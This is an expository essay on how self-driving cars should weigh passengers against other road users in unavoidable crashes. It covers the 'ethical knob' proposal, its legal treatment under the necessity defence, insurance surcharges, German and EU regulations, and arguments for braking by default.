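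Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports a series of computerised experiments that three American researchers ran with 1,225 volunteers. The volunteers, whose choices affected one another, programmed cars for situations that set self-interest against the common good, and they tended to favour cooperation. These were not life-and-death situations, however, and a person who gives way to strangers when little is at stake may not do so when her child's life is.

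The studies' methods are another reason for caution. Both samples came from online pools of paid participants, and the British one was small and had more than twice as many women as men. Respondents were spending imaginary money and were told to ignore liability, which could matter a good deal to someone choosing a selfish setting.

A lower price might also make people more willing to accept a single setting. Takaguchi and colleagues asked people to choose from pairs of cars with different settings and prices between £15,000 and £23,000. The Japanese respondents valued saving pedestrians £4,180 more than saving the most people, so a subsidy of about £4,000 might persuade them to accept a car that saves the most people. The British respondents valued saving the most people about £3,170 more than saving occupants. If these figures are roughly right, a government could pay people to accept a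 mandatory setting instead of letting them choose.

An advantage of starting with a personal ethics setting (PES) and switching to a mandatory one (MES) later is that drivers would have fewer ordinary cars to go back to by then. But the government would be taking a protective setting away from people who bought their cars partly for it. If buyers saw the change coming, the promise of choice would attract fewer of them.

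Takaguchi and colleagues concede that their argument would not apply if governments banned ordinary cars and required self-driving cars to save the most lives. Müller and Gogoll defend such a ban in their later paper. Under a ban, nobody could avoid the MES by driving an ordinary car. The utility paradox is therefore mostly an objection to introducing an MES early, and it gets weaker as ordinary cars disappear.

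### Leaving it to chance

A car could also pick its victims at random. In *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, Bodenschatz (2025) considers this as a compromise for people who approve of sacrificing passengers but won't buy a car that is certain to sacrifice them, since a random choice would give them some protection. She argues that there is a moral case for sacrificing the user, for protecting the user and for randomising, and that the circumstances of a crash can affect which case is strongest.

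Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, give several reasons for letting a car choose at random. Nobody becomes a victim because of who they are, and nobody intends any particular person's death. A human who tosses a coin can cheat, but anyone affected by a car's decision could have its code checked. They also tested the idea's appeal in a laboratory, where participants earned money at a dull task and some then had to decide whether one person or two others would lose their earnings. With real money at stake, 48% took it from the one person and 46% let the computer choose at random. The deciders' own money was safe, though, so the experiment doesn't show how people feel about a coin toss for their own lives.

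Randomising would lead to more deaths. If either one passenger or ten pedestrians must die, a coin toss leads to an average of 5.5 deaths, compared with 1 under an MES. A weighted lottery, in which each side's chance of being spared matched its share of the people in danger, would lower the average to 1.8. But the passenger would then survive only one time in eleven, and the compromise would lose most of its appeal to buyers. Randomising wouldn't remove the need for a law either, because a buyer who could have a car that always protected her would still have a selfish reason to prefer it.

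Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman think people mainly want the car to ignore personal characteristics, whether by choosing at random or in some other way. For *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), they asked 102 people about crashes that would kill one of two individuals, such as a doctor or a homeless person. When the impartial option was for the car to stay on course, 76% of answers favoured it, compared with 67% when it was a random choice.

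### Passengers who don't own the car

The purchase surveys cover only people who would own the car they ride in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes that fully self-driving cars were still not for sale, although Waymo was already running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Its passengers don't have to spend thousands of pounds on a car that might one day kill them. They may never think about the car's setting, or they may easily take another taxi if they dislike it. The fall from 59 to 21 in Bonnefon's last survey is therefore a poor guide to how they would react.

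Hired cars also change the social dilemma. If a company chooses one setting for its whole fleet, no passenger can gain by switching to a selfish one. The company still has a reason to favour its customers over other people, but a city can inspect a handful of fleets much more easily than the settings of a million private owners, and it can refuse a licence to a company that breaks the rules. An MES might therefore be easier to introduce for hired cars than in the market Gogoll and Müller had in mind, and it would put off fewer people if passengers gave it little thought.

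A PES would be more awkward in a taxi, since each passenger would have to choose a setting for a short ride or accept the company's default. Companies' known plans suggest that they would make the decision themselves. According to *All things equal*, a study of experts' opinions on such dilemmas, Mercedes-Benz has announced that it would design its cars to prioritise their occupants' safety over other road users', and Google has described in a patent how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own risk. Neither plan includes a setting that occupants can change.

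## How would an ethical knob work, and what would the law make of it?

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, who work on law and computing at the University of Bologna, imagine a car whose passenger can change its crash setting. They fear that a compulsory impartial setting would put many people off self-driving cars, and that manufacturers left to choose would favour passengers to win buyers. They had argued earlier, in *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, that only the user should decide, but *The Ethical Knob* just explores what would follow if the user did.

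The simplest knob has three positions. In the altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers if that saves someone else. In the impartial mode, every life counts the same, so the car does whatever causes the fewest deaths, and a default or a random choice settles ties. In the egoistic mode, the car always saves its passengers. The egoistic mode is a selfish setting and the impartial mode is a moral one. The altruistic mode goes beyond impartiality because, taken literally, it would kill four passengers to save one pedestrian. A user who picks it while riding with three friends is also accepting that risk on their behalf.

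A buyer could get much the same result by choosing a car with a suitable fixed setting, but a knob lets her adjust the setting when circumstances change, for instance when she has a child on board.

### Three crashes

Contissa and colleagues borrow three crashes from Bonnefon's work. In each, the car can stay on course or swerve:

1. Staying on course kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills one passer-by.
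2. Staying on course kills one pedestrian, and swerving kills the passenger.
3. Staying on course kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills the passenger.

They then ask how criminal law would treat a human driver who did not create the danger, a programmer who preset the car's behaviour, and a passenger who set the knob.

| | Driver who stays on course | Programmer who makes the car stay on course | Passenger with a knob |
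|---|---|---|---|
| **Several pedestrians or one passer-by** | Can be justified | Doubtful | The knob has no effect |
| **One pedestrian or the passenger** | Necessity applies | Depends on the country | Necessity may excuse the egoistic mode |
| **Several pedestrians or the passenger** | Necessity applies | Cannot be justified anywhere | Necessity may excuse the egoistic mode |

In the first crash, the driver can say that she let several people die rather than steer into someone, and the law condemns deliberate killing more strongly than a failure to prevent deaths. That argument is harder for a programmer to make, because she decided in advance what the car would do. Programming it to stay on course is as much a choice as programming it to swerve, and she chose the option with more deaths.

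The knob makes no difference when a crash threatens only people outside the car, because it only adjusts how the car weighs the passenger against other people. Someone other than the passenger has to supply the rule for these crashes, and Contissa and colleagues say the car should minimise deaths. Their scheme therefore already contains a mandatory setting for such cases.

The philosopher Derek Leben, drawing on Rawls, proposes a different rule, that a car should minimise the harm to whoever would be worst off. Suppose that going straight on gives one pedestrian a 0.9 risk of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a risk of 0.6. Leben's rule makes the car swerve, because that lowers the highest risk anyone faces from 0.9 to 0.6. A car that minimises deaths goes straight on, because swerving would raise the expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Contissa and colleagues find Leben's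 answer counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would face a 0.225 risk of death if the car went straight on and 0.45 if it swerved.

### Why necessity may cover the passenger

The state-of-necessity defence protects people who break the law to escape a grave danger. It differs between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The danger must be present, not of the offender's making, and impossible to avoid in another way. The offender's response must also be proportionate to the danger.

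Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe the classic example in German legal teaching. Two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one of them, and the second pushes the first off to drown. Under German law, his act is unlawful but he goes unpunished, because the law would otherwise require him to sacrifice himself. English law has been stricter. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy. A later ruling loosened the rule somewhat by letting surgeons separate conjoined twins, which killed the weaker one.

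The programmer chooses between other people while her own life is safe, so the reason for excusing the sailor on the plank doesn't apply to her. Some legal systems may extend the defence to a person who rescues others, but this is controversial. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who argues that the law does not generally allow killing an innocent person to save others. Where the defence doesn't extend that far, the programmer may be liable however she programs the car for the second crash, since she would be choosing arbitrarily between two lives.

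The knob's main legal attraction is that it gives the decision to someone whose own life is at stake. But she sets it before the trip, perhaps months before the crash, when she is not yet in danger. Contissa and colleagues think the defence may still apply because she foresaw the danger when she chose. Yet in the first crash, they say that choosing in advance removes the distinction between killing and letting die. Lin's worry about premeditation is strongest here, because if choosing in advance makes her like the programmer in that crash, it is hard to see why she is still like the frightened driver in the other two.

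Excusing an act also falls short of permitting it. A court can decline to punish the sailor without approving of what he did, whereas a regulator who licenses an egoistic mode approves it for every buyer before anyone is in danger. Even a passenger with a good defence might have to pay compensation to the victim's family.

### Putting a number on selfishness

In real crashes, the choice is rarely between two certain deaths. Contissa and colleagues therefore describe a second knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight given to the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight given to the other person's. For each course the car could take, it multiplies the endangered person's probability of dying by their weight, and it picks the course with the smaller product.

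At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the other person's. Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 0.5 risk of death. The table shows what the car does in that case and in some more extreme ones.

| Setting (x) | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Other person's risk if it goes straight | Weighted risks (passenger, other) | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30, 0.36 | swerves |
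| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30, 0.28 | goes straight |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25, 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.095, 0.05 | goes straight |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0198, 0.01 | goes straight |

The second and third rows describe the same crash, so the other person's fate depends on whether the passenger chose 0.6 or 0.5. In the fourth row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. In the last row, it does so even though swerving would have exposed her to only a 2% risk.

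The same arithmetic gives (1 − x)/x as the largest risk a passenger will accept to save someone from certain death. This is about 67% when x is 0.6, about 5% at 0.95, and about 1% at 0.99. For groups, the car also multiplies each side's weighted risk by the number of people on that side.

### How selfish may a setting be?

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the extreme settings. They would let each legal system decide how much selfishness to allow. If a manufacturer built a knob that went past that limit, both the manufacturer and the user would be liable. Within the limit, people who chose to favour themselves should pay a higher insurance premium or get less cover.

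A premium could in principle solve Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma, because it would make people pay for the danger they cause to others. Suppose that each year one car in 100,000 has a crash in which a selfish setting saves its only passenger and kills two other people, and that an insurer pays £1 million for each death. The fair surcharge for that setting is £20 a year. The passenger avoids a 1-in-100,000 annual risk of dying, which is worth the money if she values her own life at more than £2 million. Rarer crashes wouldn't change this, since the surcharge and the benefit would shrink together. The premium would deter her only if the damages for the two strangers were higher than the value she puts on her own life. Compensation would not bring the victims back, and wealthier people could more easily afford to stay selfish.

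A legal limit would work more directly. In Gogoll and Müller's example, Johanna is alone in her car and either she or the two people in the other car must die. Her car sacrifices her if her setting, x, is less than 2(1 − x), or below two-thirds. A limit of 0.65 would therefore remove the dilemma from that crash while still letting her favour herself a little. That limit would be too high if a car carrying two people met a car carrying three, because the first car would save the three only at settings below 0.6. The closer the groups are in size, the closer the limit has to be to 0.5.

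If the limit were exactly 0.5, anyone who wanted to favour herself would turn the knob to the limit and get the impartial setting. Only people willing to value their own lives less than a stranger's would still have a choice. If the law removed that choice too, perhaps to protect their companions, the knob would have only one position and the personal ethics setting would become a mandatory one.

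This is awkward for Contissa and colleagues, who wanted an alternative to a compulsory impartial setting. Selfish drivers can still endanger everyone else under a loose limit, but tightening it removes the protection that was supposed to attract them. The threat of liability may narrow drivers' choice further and return much of the decision to manufacturers. If judges decide which settings are too selfish, manufacturers will learn the answer only after someone has died, so a cautious company would offer only settings well inside any likely limit.

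In a later design, the passenger no longer sets the knob directly. In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks in simulated collisions to find a setting that balances the passenger's moral preferences against social values. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the networks that score best. Whoever decides how to score a network that follows its passenger's preferences but endangers pedestrians has much of the authority that the original knob gave to the passenger.

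### What German law allows

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for these crashes. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published twenty rules. The commission shared Millar's worry about paternalism by programmers, but it also worried that the state could prescribe a "correct" ethical course for everyone.

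Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving did not conclude that users should have a knob. Its ninth rule prohibits distinctions based on age, sex or physical or mental condition, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

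These statements support different conclusions. The commission accepted a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because this would treat the passengers as mere instruments. But it thought that programming cars to minimise victims could be different if the programming reduced every road user's risk equally, since the eventual victims would also have had reason to want it beforehand. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Lütge similarly said in his interview with TUM that the people on the plane are identifiable, whereas a car's general programming doesn't single anyone out.

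This is close to Gogoll and Müller's argument, and the lone commuter is a problem for it too, because his risk may go up. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving then refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It said the answer might differ when several people are already in imminent danger, but its members could not agree and asked for more research. Contissa and colleagues would have the car swerve into the passer-by in the first of the three crashes. The commission's ninth rule seems to forbid this if the passer-by counts as uninvolved.

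The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned only part of this into law. It requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, puts human life above other interests, and gives no weight to personal characteristics when a risk to someone's life is unavoidable. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the Act doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from a pedestrian who is obeying the law. The Act also doesn't say whether a car may count the people on each side. Kriebitz and his colleagues suspect that it follows the Kantian view that lives must not be offset, but they want the state to say so, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle the matter. They also note that the Act is mainly about public and commercial vehicles in approved areas, with a human supervisor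 who can deactivate them remotely. Few passengers would own these vehicles, so few would have an ethical knob to set.

Later rules deal with the egoistic mode more directly. A German decree of June 2022 forbids a car to put its occupants' safety above other people's when it can save the occupants only by endangering others. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted that August, contains a similar rule for approving fully automated vehicles. On the continuous knob, both appear to set the limit at 0.5. Even a default that broke ties in the passenger's favour might be illegal. Neither rule stops a car from giving its occupants less weight than other people, so a knob that turned only from altruistic to impartial might still be lawful. Neither rule specifies whether five lives count for more than one.

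### Who should fill the gap?

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the lawyer Lando Kirchmair want legislators to answer that question. With Leonie Möck, they argue that cases like the plank are a poor guide because a court judges one person's emergency after the event, whereas a legislature makes a general rule for crashes that will keep happening. If the legislature declines to make a rule and the law stops a car from saving some of the people in danger, those it could have saved die so that the law can remain "blameless". Paulo and colleagues add that European human rights law obliges states to protect people from avoidable dangers, and that this duty might extend to deciding whom a car should save.

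Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) write in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". They would give weight to public opinion and established moral theories, and use human rights to break ties. For example, public opinion is divided on whether to favour the young, and Kantians disagree with utilitarians, so Paulo and Kirchmair appeal to the right not to suffer discrimination and conclude that age should not count. They think the public clearly wants to save the larger group.

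Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, questions some of the evidence for this. Paulo and Kirchmair cite a study by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray in which 81.6% of people preferred to save more lives even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair may have read the figures backwards, and that 81.6% chose equality. That seems unlikely, because it would mean that support for equality roughly doubled between Bigman and Gray's first study and their second. In the first, 60% preferred to save more lives and 39.7% chose equality, which was the only option that didn't mention killing. The second study corrected this, which should have made equality less popular.

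Hölzer's technical objections are stronger. He is a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of self-driving cars. He says present systems cannot reliably recognise age, sex or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Swerving adds uncertainty, since other people may react unpredictably and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something its sensors missed. He concludes that cars should brake by default rather than swerve.

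Uncertainty about the risks affects the knob as well as a mandatory setting. With x at 0.6 and a 0.5 risk to the passenger, the car changes course when the other person's risk passes 0.75. If the car estimated that risk at 0.7 when it was really 0.8, it would go straight on, contrary to the passenger's setting. Errors in the estimates would often matter more than small turns of the knob.

Hölzer finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a human stays ready to take over. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if three conditions hold:

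- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path.
- It does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

A car that followed these conditions would apparently brake and stay on course in all three of Contissa and colleagues' crash scenarios, no matter how many pedestrians were ahead.

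But braking in a straight line also favours some people over others. It protects the passenger, much as the egoistic mode would, when the only way to avoid a pedestrian is to swerve into a wall, and it protects people on the pavement when a lorry blocks the lane. Hölzer has a good case for braking while cars can't predict the results of swerving. If cars become able to predict them well, lawmakers who still required braking would be choosing who bears the risk.
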